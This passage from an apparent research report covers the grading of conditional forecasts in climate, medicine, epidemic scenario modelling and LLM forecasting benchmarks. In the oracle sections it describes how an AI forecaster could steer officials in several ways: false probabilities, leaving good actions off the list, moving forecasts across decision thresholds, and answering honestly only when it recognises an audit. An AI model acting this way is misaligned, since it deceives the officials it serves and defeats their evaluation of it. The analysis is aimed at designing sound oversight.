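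The researchers first compared projected temperatures with measured ones and found 10 of the 17 projections agreed with the measurements within the uncertainty. They then compared the warming per unit of forcing, which mostly removes the error in the emissions guess. On this measure, 14 of the 17 agreed.

The best-known case is the 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues. The scenario they thought most plausible gave about 54% more warming than occurred, and critics of climate science have often cited this gap. But the scenario's forcing also grew 27% faster than the real forcing, largely because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, the family of gases that includes CFCs. After adjusting for this (1.54 divided by 1.27), the projection gave roughly 21% too much warming per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

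The correction also exposed projections that had been right for the wrong reasons. Several models from the 1970s assumed the atmosphere responds to forcing at once, ignoring the delay while the oceans absorb heat, so they warmed too much for a given forcing. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low, and the two errors roughly cancelled. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change, one projection from 1970 scored 0.91 for temperature but only 0.41 for warming per unit of forcing. The average score across all the projections was 0.69 on both measures, so the correction mostly changed which ones scored well.

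Hausfather and colleagues could do this with a single planet because warming is roughly proportional to forcing when forcing changes slowly. They used this relationship where graders of epidemic projections would use differences between states. The relationship fails when a scenario is too far from reality. Hansen's low-emissions scenario held forcing almost constant after 2000, while the oceans in the model were still warming in response to earlier forcing. This scenario therefore scored poorly on the measure and the other two scored well, although all three came from the same model.

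### Treatments that patients didn't receive

Doctors need conditional predictions about individual patients, such as the chance of surviving three years with and without a liver transplant. *Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) describes how to grade these predictions from ordinary medical records, where each patient either had the transplant or didn't. Grading the no-transplant predictions only on patients who had no transplant, which resembles scoring near misses, gives biased grades because doctors don't choose transplant patients at random.

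Suppose a hospital has 100 severe patients and 100 mild ones. Without treatment, 60% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones would die, or 40% overall. Doctors treat 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones. Among the untreated, 12 of the 20 severe patients and 16 of the 80 mild ones die, a death rate of 28%. A model that correctly predicts an average risk of 40% without treatment would appear to overestimate the risk badly.

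Keogh and van Geloven correct for this by giving more weight to patients who were unlikely to be in the untreated group. A severe patient had only a 20% chance of going untreated, so each untreated severe patient counts as five patients. A mild patient had an 80% chance, so each counts as 1.25. The weighted deaths are 12 × 5 + 16 × 1.25 = 80 out of 200, which is the correct 40%. When treatment can start or stop over time, they drop a patient's record from the moment the patient departs from the treatment plan, and recalculate the weights over time.

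Chen and colleagues' method for decision markets uses the same correction, in which the reader divides a forecaster's score by the probability of the action she took. The reader in a decision market sets that probability herself, while a medical statistician has to estimate it from records. The estimate is reliable only if the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. The treatment in the records must also be the same as the one in the prediction, and every kind of patient must have had some chance of receiving each option.

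When Keogh and van Geloven deliberately broke one of these assumptions in simulations, their estimates became biased, but in 58 of 64 comparisons they were still less biased than estimates from the matching patients alone. They also applied the method to records of 43,190 people on the US waiting list for livers. The model they graded predicted that, on average, 54.1% would die or become too ill for surgery within three years without a transplant, against 11.7% with one. Both figures were close to the weighted outcomes. But the model was much better at ranking patients by their risk without a transplant than by their risk with one, which it ranked barely better than chance. A surgeon could therefore rely on it to identify who most needed a liver, but not to predict who would do best after receiving one.

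Ignoring the problem can lead developers to pick the wrong model. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2023) reports a simulation in which the goal was to predict outcomes if nobody received treatment. Ordinary scoring on all patients gave one model an error of 2.9 and another 5.5. Their true errors for untreated patients were 3.6 and 1.0, so ordinary scoring favoured the model whose true error was more than three times as large.

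Boyer and colleagues then graded a standard model of heart disease on how well it predicted risk without statins. Ordinary scoring gave an error of 0.069. Three ways of correcting for statin use gave 0.086, 0.090 and 0.109. These three figures should be about the same if the methods' assumptions hold, so at least one of the supporting statistical models was probably wrong. Still, under all three corrections, the error was higher than under ordinary scoring, and a model built specifically for patients without statins did better.

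### When the oracle influences which answers get checked

Howerton and Lessler tested their methods only on epidemic models, so we can only reason about whether they would work for an AI oracle. The most obvious difficulty is that the rerun method assumes the realised scenario is unrelated to the model's error. That assumption is plausible if few people in a state decide whether to get vaccinated based on the projections, but it fails if officials act on an oracle's answers.

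Even an honest oracle would get a misleading grade if it were graded only on scenarios that happened. Suppose 50 regions ask how many weekly admissions they would have under a new policy, and the true answer is 1,000 everywhere. The oracle forecasts 800 for half the regions and 1,200 for the rest, so its average error is zero. Each region adopts the policy only if its forecast is below 1,000. The 25 regions that adopt it all had a forecast of 800, but they have 1,000 admissions. An evaluator who looks only at those regions will conclude that the oracle always underestimates admissions under the policy.

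A dishonest oracle could get a perfect grade. In the earlier example, a good outcome has a 50% chance under action 1 and a 25% chance under action 2, but the oracle reports 20% and 25%. If all 50 regions follow its advice, they take action 2, where its forecast is exactly right. A curve fitted to 50 errors of zero also gives an estimated error of zero for action 1, although the real error is 30 percentage points. Having 50 regions instead of one doesn't help, because the false forecast leads them all to choose the same action.

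Hospitals already have a milder version of this problem. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) explains that these algorithms are difficult to monitor because clinicians tend to treat the patients flagged as high-risk. The untreated patients are then mostly those with low predicted risk, and the mix changes as clinicians come to trust the algorithm more.

Estimating the missing outcomes is more promising, because evaluators can treat the oracle's forecasts as one more influence on the decision. If officials' decisions depend only on the forecasts, recorded facts and chance, then two regions with the same forecasts and recorded facts can choose differently only by chance, and comparing them is fair. But if officials always do what the forecasts recommend, regions with the same forecasts all make the same choice, and this comparison is impossible. *Measuring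 Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) notes that weighting has the same problem when a fixed threshold decides who gets an intervention. It adds that the control group of a randomised trial gives an unbiased estimate of how well a model predicts outcomes without the intervention.

A fixed threshold also allows a comparison between regions just above and just below it. If every region closes its schools when the oracle forecasts more than 1,000 admissions, regions with forecasts of 990 and 1,010 should be almost identical apart from the closure. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts this design to medical algorithms, assuming that nobody can manipulate who falls on which side of the threshold. An oracle that knew the threshold could move a region across it by changing a forecast by 2%. Officials could keep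 the threshold secret, but the oracle might infer it from their past decisions.

Good estimates of the missing outcomes would also remove much of the incentive to steer. If evaluators could score the oracle's answers about both actions, reporting 20% for action 1 would worsen its Brier score by 0.09, whichever action the regions took. But an oracle trained on such scores would learn to predict the evaluators' estimates, including their errors. If their statistical model put the chance of a good outcome ten points too high, the highest-scoring forecast would also be ten points too high. When the estimates are used only to compare several epidemic models, by contrast, such an error affects every model's measured bias equally.

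### Rerunning an AI without hindsight

An AI has an advantage over a human team because its developer can keep an exact copy of it as it was in October. Epidemic modellers who rerun a model in May know what happened in the winter, and may adjust the model without meaning to. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, point out that such a copy can't have seen any outcome from after its training data ended, as long as it has no search tools and nobody trains it further.

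The copy must be the old model, not a newer one told to ignore recent events. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine language models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models did better on events they had learned about in training than on events they couldn't have known, and the instruction removed only 48% of this advantage. On questions about late 2024, a model whose training data covered that period had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better), against 0.204 for a model whose data ended earlier. The two did about equally well on questions whose answers neither could have known. Reading the models' reasoning was not a reliable way to detect the use of later knowledge, because the reasoning rarely mentioned anything from after the cut-off date.

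*TEMPO* (2026) proposes training models to use only evidence from before a given date. That may work better than an instruction, but the model still contains the later facts, so an evaluator with access to the old copy has little reason to prefer a model trained this way. Evaluators also can't easily detect hindsight from scores. Zhang and Stadie found that four of five leading models did better on older questions than on newer ones even when every outcome came after their training, because the models had more information about the period just before their data ended.

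For past events, a suitable old copy often doesn't exist. In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2026) built an epidemic model in which a language model estimates how people change their contacts in response to policies and infections. They tested it on the autumn 2020 Covid wave in France, but the language model was trained years later. They hid the dates and the name of the disease from it. Revealing these details made little difference, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out hindsight.

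Mao and colleagues reran their model with the policies that France actually adopted and withheld the later hospital admissions, so the policies contributed no scenario deviation. Across 13 starting dates, the average error was 2.8% one week ahead and 21.7% four weeks ahead. They then used the model to project that admissions over four weeks would have been 45.8% higher if France had kept its October rules instead of imposing a lockdown. They note that accuracy under the real policy doesn't establish the accuracy of that figure. Model B in the vaccination example shows how wrong such a comparison can be, and with only one country, there is no other lockdown decision from the same weeks to check the projection against.

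Even a frozen copy can get hints about what happened from the question. If evaluators ask what would happen with 43% coverage and a new variant in November, the oracle may infer that both occurred. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a similar leak in tests that draw their questions from later news reports, which mostly cover things that happened.

A frozen copy may also answer strategically. An oracle that has learned to steer its readers could recognise a rerun as an audit and answer honestly. For example, it might have told the minister that action 1 had a 20% chance of success but report 50% in the rerun, since nobody will act on the answer. Evaluators could catch this by including the original question in the rerun, but an exact copy of the original conversation would only produce the original answer, and any change might reveal the test.

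A better option is to collect the answers in advance. Human teams usually project only a few scenarios, but an AI could answer for every level of coverage from 20% to 80%. Someone independent could store the answers until the season was over and then look up the one for the coverage that occurred. This is a version of the stand-in models that Howerton and Lessler suggest. It keeps hindsight from affecting the answers and makes a rerun unnecessary. The oracle would still have little reason to be honest about levels of coverage that it expected its own answers to prevent.

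### Decisions that happen only once

Many of the questions people most want to ask an oracle concern a single decision, such as whether a country should close its schools this winter, so graders don't have 50 locations to compare. Records from other countries may help, but those countries differ in many ways that affect both the decision and the outcome, and their governments may have consulted the same oracle.

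Evaluators could pool the oracle's answers about hundreds of unrelated decisions, but they would still test only its answers about the actions people chose.

Climate scientists could grade projections with only one planet to observe because they could independently check the physical relationship between forcing and warming. Few policies have such a reliable link between cause and effect, but an oracle could break its answer into steps. For a school closure, it might predict how many parents would stay at home, how much children's contacts would fall, and how much that would slow the disease. Evaluators could check the last step against other epidemics and the first two against a short closure in a few towns. Each step would still need to hold for a long national closure, when parents may run out of leave and children may start meeting elsewhere.

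## Can published scenarios still change what happens?

A conditional question is supposed to ensure that the prediction affects the outcome only through the reader's choice of action. But epidemic modellers usually publish their scenarios, and published scenarios can affect events in other ways. Readers may mistake a scenario for a forecast, people may change behaviour that the scenario held fixed, and whoever selects the scenarios can shape the decision before anyone calculates a number. Two well-known Covid cases and one from the West African Ebola epidemic give some idea of how often these effects occur, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

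### The 2014 Ebola projections

In September 2014, Ebola cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days. Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014) projected the epidemic's course in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, using a spreadsheet model built at CDC. Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 2,914 cases by the end of August. The model projected about 550,000 reported cases in the two countries by 20 January 2015 if the trend continued without additional interventions or changes in behaviour such as safer burials. The team estimated that the true number of cases was 2.5 times the reported number, so they also gave a corrected figure of 1.4 million.

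Their other scenarios were more hopeful. If about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings that limited transmission by late December, the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January. If treatment units began to expand on 23 September, new cases would peak at 1,335 a day, but a month's delay would raise the peak to 4,178. With two months' delay, there would be 10,184 new cases a day by 20 January and the number would still be rising.

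Governments did send more help, and by mid-January about 21,000 cases had been reported. AP's *CDC's top modeler makes estimates and courts controversy* described the estimate of 1.4 million as 65 times worse than what happened, but that estimate included unreported cases. The projection for reported cases alone was 550,000, which was about 26 times too high as a forecast. Meltzer and colleagues hadn't offered it as a forecast, and they wrote that the higher projections would become very unlikely as the planned measures took effect.

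### Readers who took the scenario for a forecast

At a press briefing on the day of publication (CDC, 2014), a reporter asked about the projections, and the agency's director, Tom Frieden, corrected her, saying, "These are not projections." He said CDC had outlined what might happen in different scenarios. But he had used the word himself a few minutes earlier, when he said he was confident that "the most dire projections" would not come to pass. Christopher Dye of the World Health Organization similarly told the public radio station KUNR (2014) that such figures are not a statement of what is going to happen.

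Many headlines dropped the condition anyway. *Don't treat worst-case scenarios as facts* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2014) quotes one from the Washington Post: "CDC: Ebola Could Infect 1.4 Million in Liberia and Sierra Leone by January". The article criticises this coverage but wrongly presents CDC's two figures for 30 September, 8,000 and 21,000, as a best case and a worst case. Both come from the same scenario, and the larger one includes unreported cases. Six weeks later, *Models overestimate Ebola cases* (Butler, Nature, 2014) reported that the outbreak hadn't matched the high projections, and that this raised questions about how useful models are during an outbreak.

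It is understandable that people confuse scenario projections with forecasts. Howerton and colleagues concede that there is "no bright line" between the two, and Meltzer and colleagues referred to their model's "forecasts" when they checked its accuracy. The condition matters more the further ahead the projected date is. Help announced in September could hardly change the number of cases a week later, so the figure of 8,000 for 30 September was in effect a forecast. It was fairly accurate, since CJR puts the actual count at 7,178. The figure for January depended almost entirely on whether the condition held.

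### Error or success?

Frieden and Damon (2015) later defended the model in *Ebola in West Africa*, pointing out that the scenario with intervention gave 10,000 to 27,000 cases for Liberia by 21 January, close to the 8,500 to 24,000 they say occurred. This match supports the model less than it seems to, because testing the scenario requires knowing what share of patients was really isolated each month. They infer from the similar curves that the share must have followed the scenario, so errors in the model and in the assumed share could have cancelled out.

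The evidence about the scenario without intervention is better. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, report that the model had projected about 23,000 reported cases in Liberia by 31 October if nothing changed. The actual number was 6,525. They refitted the model to the later data and estimated that isolating patients in treatment units and community settings had prevented about 9,100 cases since 23 September.

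In the refitted model, isolation explains little more than half of the gap. With no isolation after 23 September, that model gives about 15,300 cases, nearly 8,000 fewer than the original projection, even though the original assumed that about 18% of patients were isolated. Either the epidemic had begun to slow before 23 September, or the original model overestimated its growth. A slowdown before that date can't have been a reaction to the scenarios, because CDC published them that day.

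Akst, in *Study Ebola Predictions Overstated*, reports on another analysis that found the predictions had failed partly because of the methods used and partly because the response worked. *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* caught the turning point with a simpler method. It fitted S-shaped growth curves to Liberia's case counts and found that exponential growth was over by late October. But it projected that the epidemic would infect only 0.1% to 0.12% of the population, at most about 5,200 people, and Liberia had already reported more cases than that by the end of the month.

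The public dispute was mostly about motives. Meltzer told AP "I am not sorry" and dismissed accuracy for its own sake as "merely interesting". Aaron King, a disease modeller at the University of Michigan, replied that people lose confidence in public health when officials raise false alarms. David Ozonoff, a professor of environmental health, argued that calling an estimate motivational is another way of saying it isn't scientific.

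The 1.4 million projection assumed both that nobody would send more help and that people would go on behaving as before. Donors controlled only whether they sent help. It was close to impossible that behaviour would stay the same, since 1.4 million cases would have meant Ebola in more than one in eight people across the two countries. People at risk did go out less and avoid physical contact, according to The Economist's *Predictions with a purpose*. A government deciding whether to send help needed to know what would happen without it, given how people would react. Holding behaviour fixed exaggerated the benefit of sending help, even if the calculation was otherwise perfect. Meltzer and colleagues listed this problem among their limitations and suggested that three months might be a more appropriate horizon, but their headline figure was for nearly five months after their data ended.

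### Did the projections speed up the response?

Frieden and Damon write that the model was key to increasing the speed and scale of the American and global response. Keiji Fukuda of the World Health Organization told AP that he thought it had galvanised countries. Frieden ran the agency that built the model and Fukuda used to work there, so neither is neutral, but both were in a position to know its effect.

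The timing complicates their claim. President Obama had announced the main American response a week before CDC published the scenarios, and at the briefing officials listed pledges from Britain and other countries that had followed his announcement. Publication can't have caused that response or those pledges. The model might have, because Frieden said CDC had created it several weeks earlier, and officials could have used the results in private.

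Frieden and Damon's more specific claims, that the 70% threshold led to community isolation facilities and to contracts for safe burial teams, are easier to believe. But nobody has shown how much of this would have happened anyway. Colin Brown, an infectious disease researcher at King's College London, made the same point about the whole response in Popular Science's *Why The Ebola Epidemic Is (So Far) Less Devastating Than Scientists Predicted*. The scenarios probably influenced governments to some extent, but there is no comparable evidence that they affected the behaviour of people in Liberia, who could see the epidemic for themselves.

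Governments acted, so nobody could test the no-action scenario directly. But CDC's modellers had published their method, so others could check the arithmetic. If an oracle exaggerated the consequences of inaction, others might not be able to check even its arithmetic.

### Three ways a pandemic model can affect a pandemic

A more influential case began on 16 March 2020, when a team at Imperial College London published a report on how different policies would affect Covid deaths and demand for intensive care in Britain and the United States. In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, the philosophers van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) argue that the report may have influenced scientific advice, government policy and individual behaviour.

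SAGE, the group of scientists advising the British government, at first listed options without recommending a goal. By 9 March it was recommending that the government slow the epidemic with some combination of measures, and on 18 March it recommended a specific one, closing schools at once. SAGE had first discussed the Imperial report two days earlier. One of the report's graphs showed how far demand for intensive care would exceed the number of beds, and the philosopher Jonathan Birch suggests that some members hadn't realised how large the shortfall was. This is plausible, but the epidemic was also worsening rapidly that week, so the timing is only weak evidence that the report changed SAGE's advice.

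The evidence is stronger for government policy. Britain abandoned its earlier strategy on the day of the report, and within days it had adopted almost all the measures the Imperial team recommended. Van Basshuysen and colleagues consider the effect clear, but note that it didn't make the projections wrong. The report gave a projection for each combination of policies and influenced which one came closest to what happened, which is how a conditional forecast is meant to work.

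An effect on individual behaviour would be different, because it could change what happens under each policy. One of the three inputs that most affect the Imperial model's results is how much social distancing reduces people's contacts. The right value depends on how people interpret the rules. For much of the pandemic, Germany let a household meet one other person at a time. Someone could obey that rule by seeing a different friend every night or the same friend all winter. If a frightening graph persuades people to keep to one friend, the policy works better than the model assumed, and the projection for that policy is too pessimistic.

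Van Basshuysen and colleagues admit that this third effect is more speculative. People in many places cut their contacts before governments told them to, but they may have been reacting to news of rising cases, which they would have heard without any model. Separating the effect of the projections from that of the news would require comparing places with similar epidemics but different exposure to the projections, and van Basshuysen and colleagues cite no such comparison.

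Mistaking a scenario for a forecast may also weaken the response to later advice. Critics compared the Imperial team's projections for an uncontrolled or lightly controlled epidemic with the much lower number of deaths that followed, and concluded that the model was too pessimistic. This may have made the British government more reluctant to impose a short lockdown in autumn 2020, when SAGE was calling for one with increasing urgency. The evidence for this is weak, since the government also had economic and political reasons to refuse.

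### Is influence the purpose?

Modellers can fairly reply to much of this that they produce scenarios to help people make better decisions, so a scenario that changes a decision has served its purpose. Meltzer told Popular Science that his team knew, or very much hoped, that they would be wrong. Van Basshuysen and colleagues compare modellers to a doctor who tells a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years if he goes on smoking and drinking. Nobody thinks worse of the doctor if the patient stops and lives.

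They conclude that we should judge a model by its influence as well as its accuracy. But they add that modellers shouldn't build, select or deploy a model for the influence it will have. They call doing so "wishful modelling". Consequence-invariant training places a similar restriction on AI developers.

The reply covers only influence through an informed decision. It doesn't cover a reader who mistakes the scenario for a forecast, or a public whose reaction makes the scenario inaccurate. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) extend the argument from epidemic models to predictive systems in general and ask who is responsible for such effects. They argue that self-affecting predictions create new duties for developers, organisations that deploy the systems, regulators and policy-makers. They also argue that researchers on algorithmic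 fairness have paid far more attention to bias and discrimination than to these predictions.

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen define these duties more specifically in *Making a Murderer*, a related paper on tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. They say that developers and users must ensure that such a tool predicts only behaviour that doesn't depend on the prediction, and must answer for any harm if it fails to do so. The first duty in effect requires forecast-invariance, which an agency that publishes national scenarios can rarely guarantee. The agency could still accept the second duty, for example by stating which behaviour each scenario holds fixed and checking afterwards whether publication changed it.

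### Who chose the Omicron scenarios?

In December 2021, British ministers were deciding whether to tighten Covid restrictions in England as the Omicron variant spread. Modellers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine projected roughly 25,000 to 75,000 deaths by the end of April without further measures, depending on how well the variant evaded immunity and how well boosters worked. Their main scenarios assumed that Omicron was as severe as the earlier Delta variant, although doctors in South Africa were already reporting milder illness.

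On 18 December, Fraser Nelson, the editor of The Spectator, asked on Twitter why the modellers hadn't included a milder variant. Graham Medley, who chaired the government's committee of epidemic modellers, answered that the modellers generally model what officials ask for, after discussing what policy teams need, and that decision makers are mostly interested in situations that require a decision. Nelson and other critics concluded that officials were commissioning only scenarios that would justify restrictions.

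Medley's answer makes sense for emergency planning, since a hospital doesn't need to prepare for a wave it can easily handle. It is less convincing for decisions about restrictions. A minister needs to know whether restrictions might turn out to be unnecessary, and she can't learn that from scenarios that all assume high severity. The American hub handled the same uncertainty better. Runge and colleagues report that its December 2021 round used a broad range of severity assumptions because so little was known about the variant.

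The exchange is good evidence that officials helped determine which scenarios were produced, but poor evidence that the selection changed what happened. The government decided against further restrictions in England despite any pressure from the gloomier scenarios. Many people did cancel their plans that month, but they had also seen record case numbers and heard the chief medical officer advise them to socialise less.

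Defenders of scenario modelling can point out that Nelson could object because the severity assumption was in writing. Explicit assumptions are easier to challenge than a forecaster's private judgement. CDC went further in 2014 and released its spreadsheet, so anyone could change the numbers and see the result. But critics can only challenge what modellers have written down, and in an emergency they may have only a few days to do it.

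### Choosing the scenarios

Nelson's complaint is about scenario design, which comes before any modelling. According to Runge and colleagues, the interventions in a set of scenarios usually come from questions that decision makers ask directly. The uncertainties are harder to choose because there are so many, and designers often rely on their own judgement about which will matter most. The US hub took between 3 and 86 days to design a round, with a median of about a month.

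Designers also choose which outcomes to report, and Runge and colleagues warn that this choice can strongly influence which interventions the results favour. If modellers report only hospital admissions, the results show the benefits of closing businesses but not the harms. If they also report how many weeks businesses stay closed, a shorter closure may look better. Van Basshuysen and colleagues similarly worry that Covid models, by focusing on deaths and intensive care, may have drawn attention away from economic and psychological harm.

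This influence isn't always a fault. Runge and colleagues say that modellers sometimes include an intervention nobody has asked about, to nudge officials into considering it. They also cite evidence from psychology that decision makers often need help stating their concerns. In 2022, the hub compared offering a new booster to a limited age range with offering it more widely. Showing policymakers the results led to another round on whether releasing the boosters earlier would help. Limiting modellers to the questions they receive would have made such exchanges harder. Runge and colleagues instead recommend recording the purpose and assumptions of each design, and adding scenarios, including one without the intervention, that reflect the views of people who disagree about the decision.

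### If the AI proposes the interventions

An oracle could examine far more scenarios than a group of human teams, and its users may also want it to suggest the interventions. This would give the oracle a new way to steer its users. In the earlier example, a good outcome has a 50% chance under action 1 and a 25% chance under action 2. An oracle that writes the list of actions could steer users towards action 2 by leaving out action 1, even while describing action 2 accurately.

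The oracle gains exactly as much as it would by lying about action 1, but every answer it gives is true. Neither occasional random choices among the listed actions nor an audit of the forecasts would expose the omission.

Competition between equally well-informed predictors removes this incentive, and so does penalising only the gap between the forecast and the true distribution. But neither method gives the oracle a reason to include good options. Rewarding it for good outcomes would give it one, but would also give it an incentive to influence what happens.

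It is safer if the oracle that makes the forecasts doesn't also choose the scenarios. Officials could write the first list themselves and let outside critics add to it, as Nelson in effect tried to do on Twitter. If they want an AI's suggestions, they can ask a different system, although two copies of the same model might tend to suggest the same options. The list should always include what officials would do if they had no oracle, with people free to react as they normally would. An oracle can answer extra questions in minutes, so there is little reason to limit critics to the four scenarios that a human hub can manage. But a minister can't read hundreds of answers, and whoever summarises them for her will again be selecting scenarios.

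## How well do current AI systems predict the effects of interventions?

Even an honest oracle is of little use if it can't predict which policy would work better. Accuracy on forecasting questions with no condition attached gives a baseline for how well AI systems predict human affairs.

### Forecasts with no condition attached

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and AI systems. In September 2025, an AI from the British startup Mantic came eighth (NDTV, 2025, *AI Beats Humans In Predicting Future At International Competition*). By 20 August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in that summer's contest (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). When the contest ended in September, AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won (AFP, October 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*).

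Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In summer 2026 the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935) (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points.

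In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the finding of parity. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but it reasonably points out that forecasts from AI systems that rely on market prices will move whenever the market does. This reliance matters more for conditional questions, because when a minister asks about a policy that nobody has proposed before, there will rarely be a market price for the oracle to copy.

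### Why randomised experiments are the cleanest test

In a randomised experiment, people are assigned at random to receive the intervention or not. The two groups are alike on average beforehand, so a later difference between them estimates the effect of the intervention rather than of whatever usually leads people to receive it. A forecaster who predicts that difference is predicting the effect of do(A), and evaluators can score the prediction directly.

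Testing a model's predictions against experiments avoids two problems that make conditional forecasts hard to grade. Both conditions occur in an experiment, so evaluators don't have to estimate what would have happened under a condition that never occurred. And if the researchers run the experiment whatever the model predicts, the model can't avoid a test by discouraging people from taking an action.

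The measured effect is still only an estimate. If f is the forecast, τ the true effect and SE the standard error of the measured effect, the expected squared error is

(f − τ)² + SE².

The second term is sampling noise, which no forecaster can predict. With a standard error (SE) of 0.08, even a perfect forecast of the true effect has an expected squared error of 0.0064. Subtracting SE² from each squared error removes this noise on average.

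### The early results with GPT-4

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 simulated how such samples would answer after seeing each experiment's materials, and the difference in simulated answers between conditions was the predicted effect. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, equalling or beating the accuracy of human forecasters. For unpublished studies, which GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen in training, the correlation was 0.90, so memory of published results doesn't explain the accuracy.

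A high correlation shows that a model ranks effects well, but not that it gets their size right. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect even though every predicted effect is three times too large. An official could use those predictions to pick the best message, but not to decide whether that message is worth its cost. Earlier models tended to exaggerate effects. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) cites several comparisons in which simulations got the order or direction of effects right but inflated their size.

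GPT-4 was also weaker on effects that depend on circumstances. *The AI interviewer* describes a test by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments. It reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, a message might persuade the young but not the old. The answers to policy questions often depend on such interactions.

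Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, moved from surveys to field experiments, which measure what people do in everyday settings. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that GPT-4 chose the right outcome about 78% of the time but did worse on studies about gender and studies outside Western countries.

### Forecasting registered trials in 2026

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) is the most informative recent test. Economists often register a public plan for a trial before they have results. Vivalt gave such plans to six models and asked for the size of each effect, with a range of uncertainty. In one question, the models had to estimate how many percentage points a group of pricing treatments would add to the chance that a shop visitor makes a purchase. The main sample has 1,459 questions from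 36 papers, nearly all of them randomised trials.

Vivalt took several precautions against memorised results:

- Each model answered only questions from papers released after its reported training cut-off, without web search or other tools.
- Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts, authors' web pages and the press, and dropped a whole paper if any of its results had come out early.
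- The models had to report any result they recalled. They recalled none from the papers in the study but did recall some from papers Vivalt had excluded, so this check can detect at least some leaks.
- Vivalt removed the best-forecast papers one after another, in case those were the leaked ones. Every model still beat the benchmark on the rest.

Vivalt compared effects on sales, test scores and other outcomes by expressing them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another. On a test with a standard deviation of 100 points, an effect of 0.05 SD is 5 points. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 SD on 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026.

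That figure is less impressive than it seems, because most effects in such trials are small. Always predicting the average effect from the other papers would give a median error of 0.082 SD. The table compares mean squared errors for the papers released since May. The last column covers the 538 questions with a known standard error.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | After removing sampling noise |
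|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |

Astra's squared error is 39% lower than that of the average-effect benchmark, or 55% lower after removing noise. Astra can therefore tell effective treatments from ineffective ones, though the benchmark is crude and no human forecasters answered the same questions in the study. GPT-5.1 is clearly worse than the other models, and the differences among the newer models are small.

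The exaggeration of effect sizes seen in earlier work has mostly disappeared. For three of the newest models, reported effects rose by 0.86 to 0.90 SD for each additional 1 SD of predicted effect, where perfect calibration would give 1 SD. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly well calibrated. Their 80% intervals contained the reported effect 75% to 83% of the time, except for GPT-5.1's, which did so 65% of the time, and effects with wider intervals were harder to predict. A funder could therefore trust the narrow forecasts more and run trials where the intervals are wide. Interval width also affects which treatments look best, since choosing the top tenth by the optimistic end of the interval instead of the mean would change 21% to 40% of the choices.

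It is uncertain how far these results extend to other questions. Vivalt's models generated 14,103 questions from the plans, but most had no matching result in the papers, and others were excluded because the effect couldn't be standardised or the match was too loose. Vivalt also favoured trials with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to forecast. Forecast errors tended to be smaller for studies with longer descriptions. This fits Hudson's advice to describe actions in detail, but Vivalt notes that the studies may also differ in other ways.

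The bigger gap is between a trial and a national policy. A trial usually changes things for some people while the world around them stays the same. Closing every school in a country also affects employers, hospitals and what parents expect from one another, and there may be few similar cases to learn from. A model that predicts the effect of a pricing scheme to within a few hundredths of a standard deviation could still be badly wrong about the effects of closing every school.

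### Realistic answers, wrong effects

Many researchers would like to test policies on populations simulated by language models. They often check these simulations by comparing the simulated answers with real people's answers. Li and Ji tested whether this check indicates how well a simulation predicts the effects of interventions.

A simulation that predicts outcomes more accurately does not necessarily predict the effects of interventions more accurately. Suppose people rate a policy at 60 without a message and 62 with it. One simulation gives 50 and 52, so both ratings are ten points too low, but it gets the two-point effect exactly right. Another gives 61 and 58, which are much closer to the real ratings, but it wrongly predicts that the message lowers the rating.

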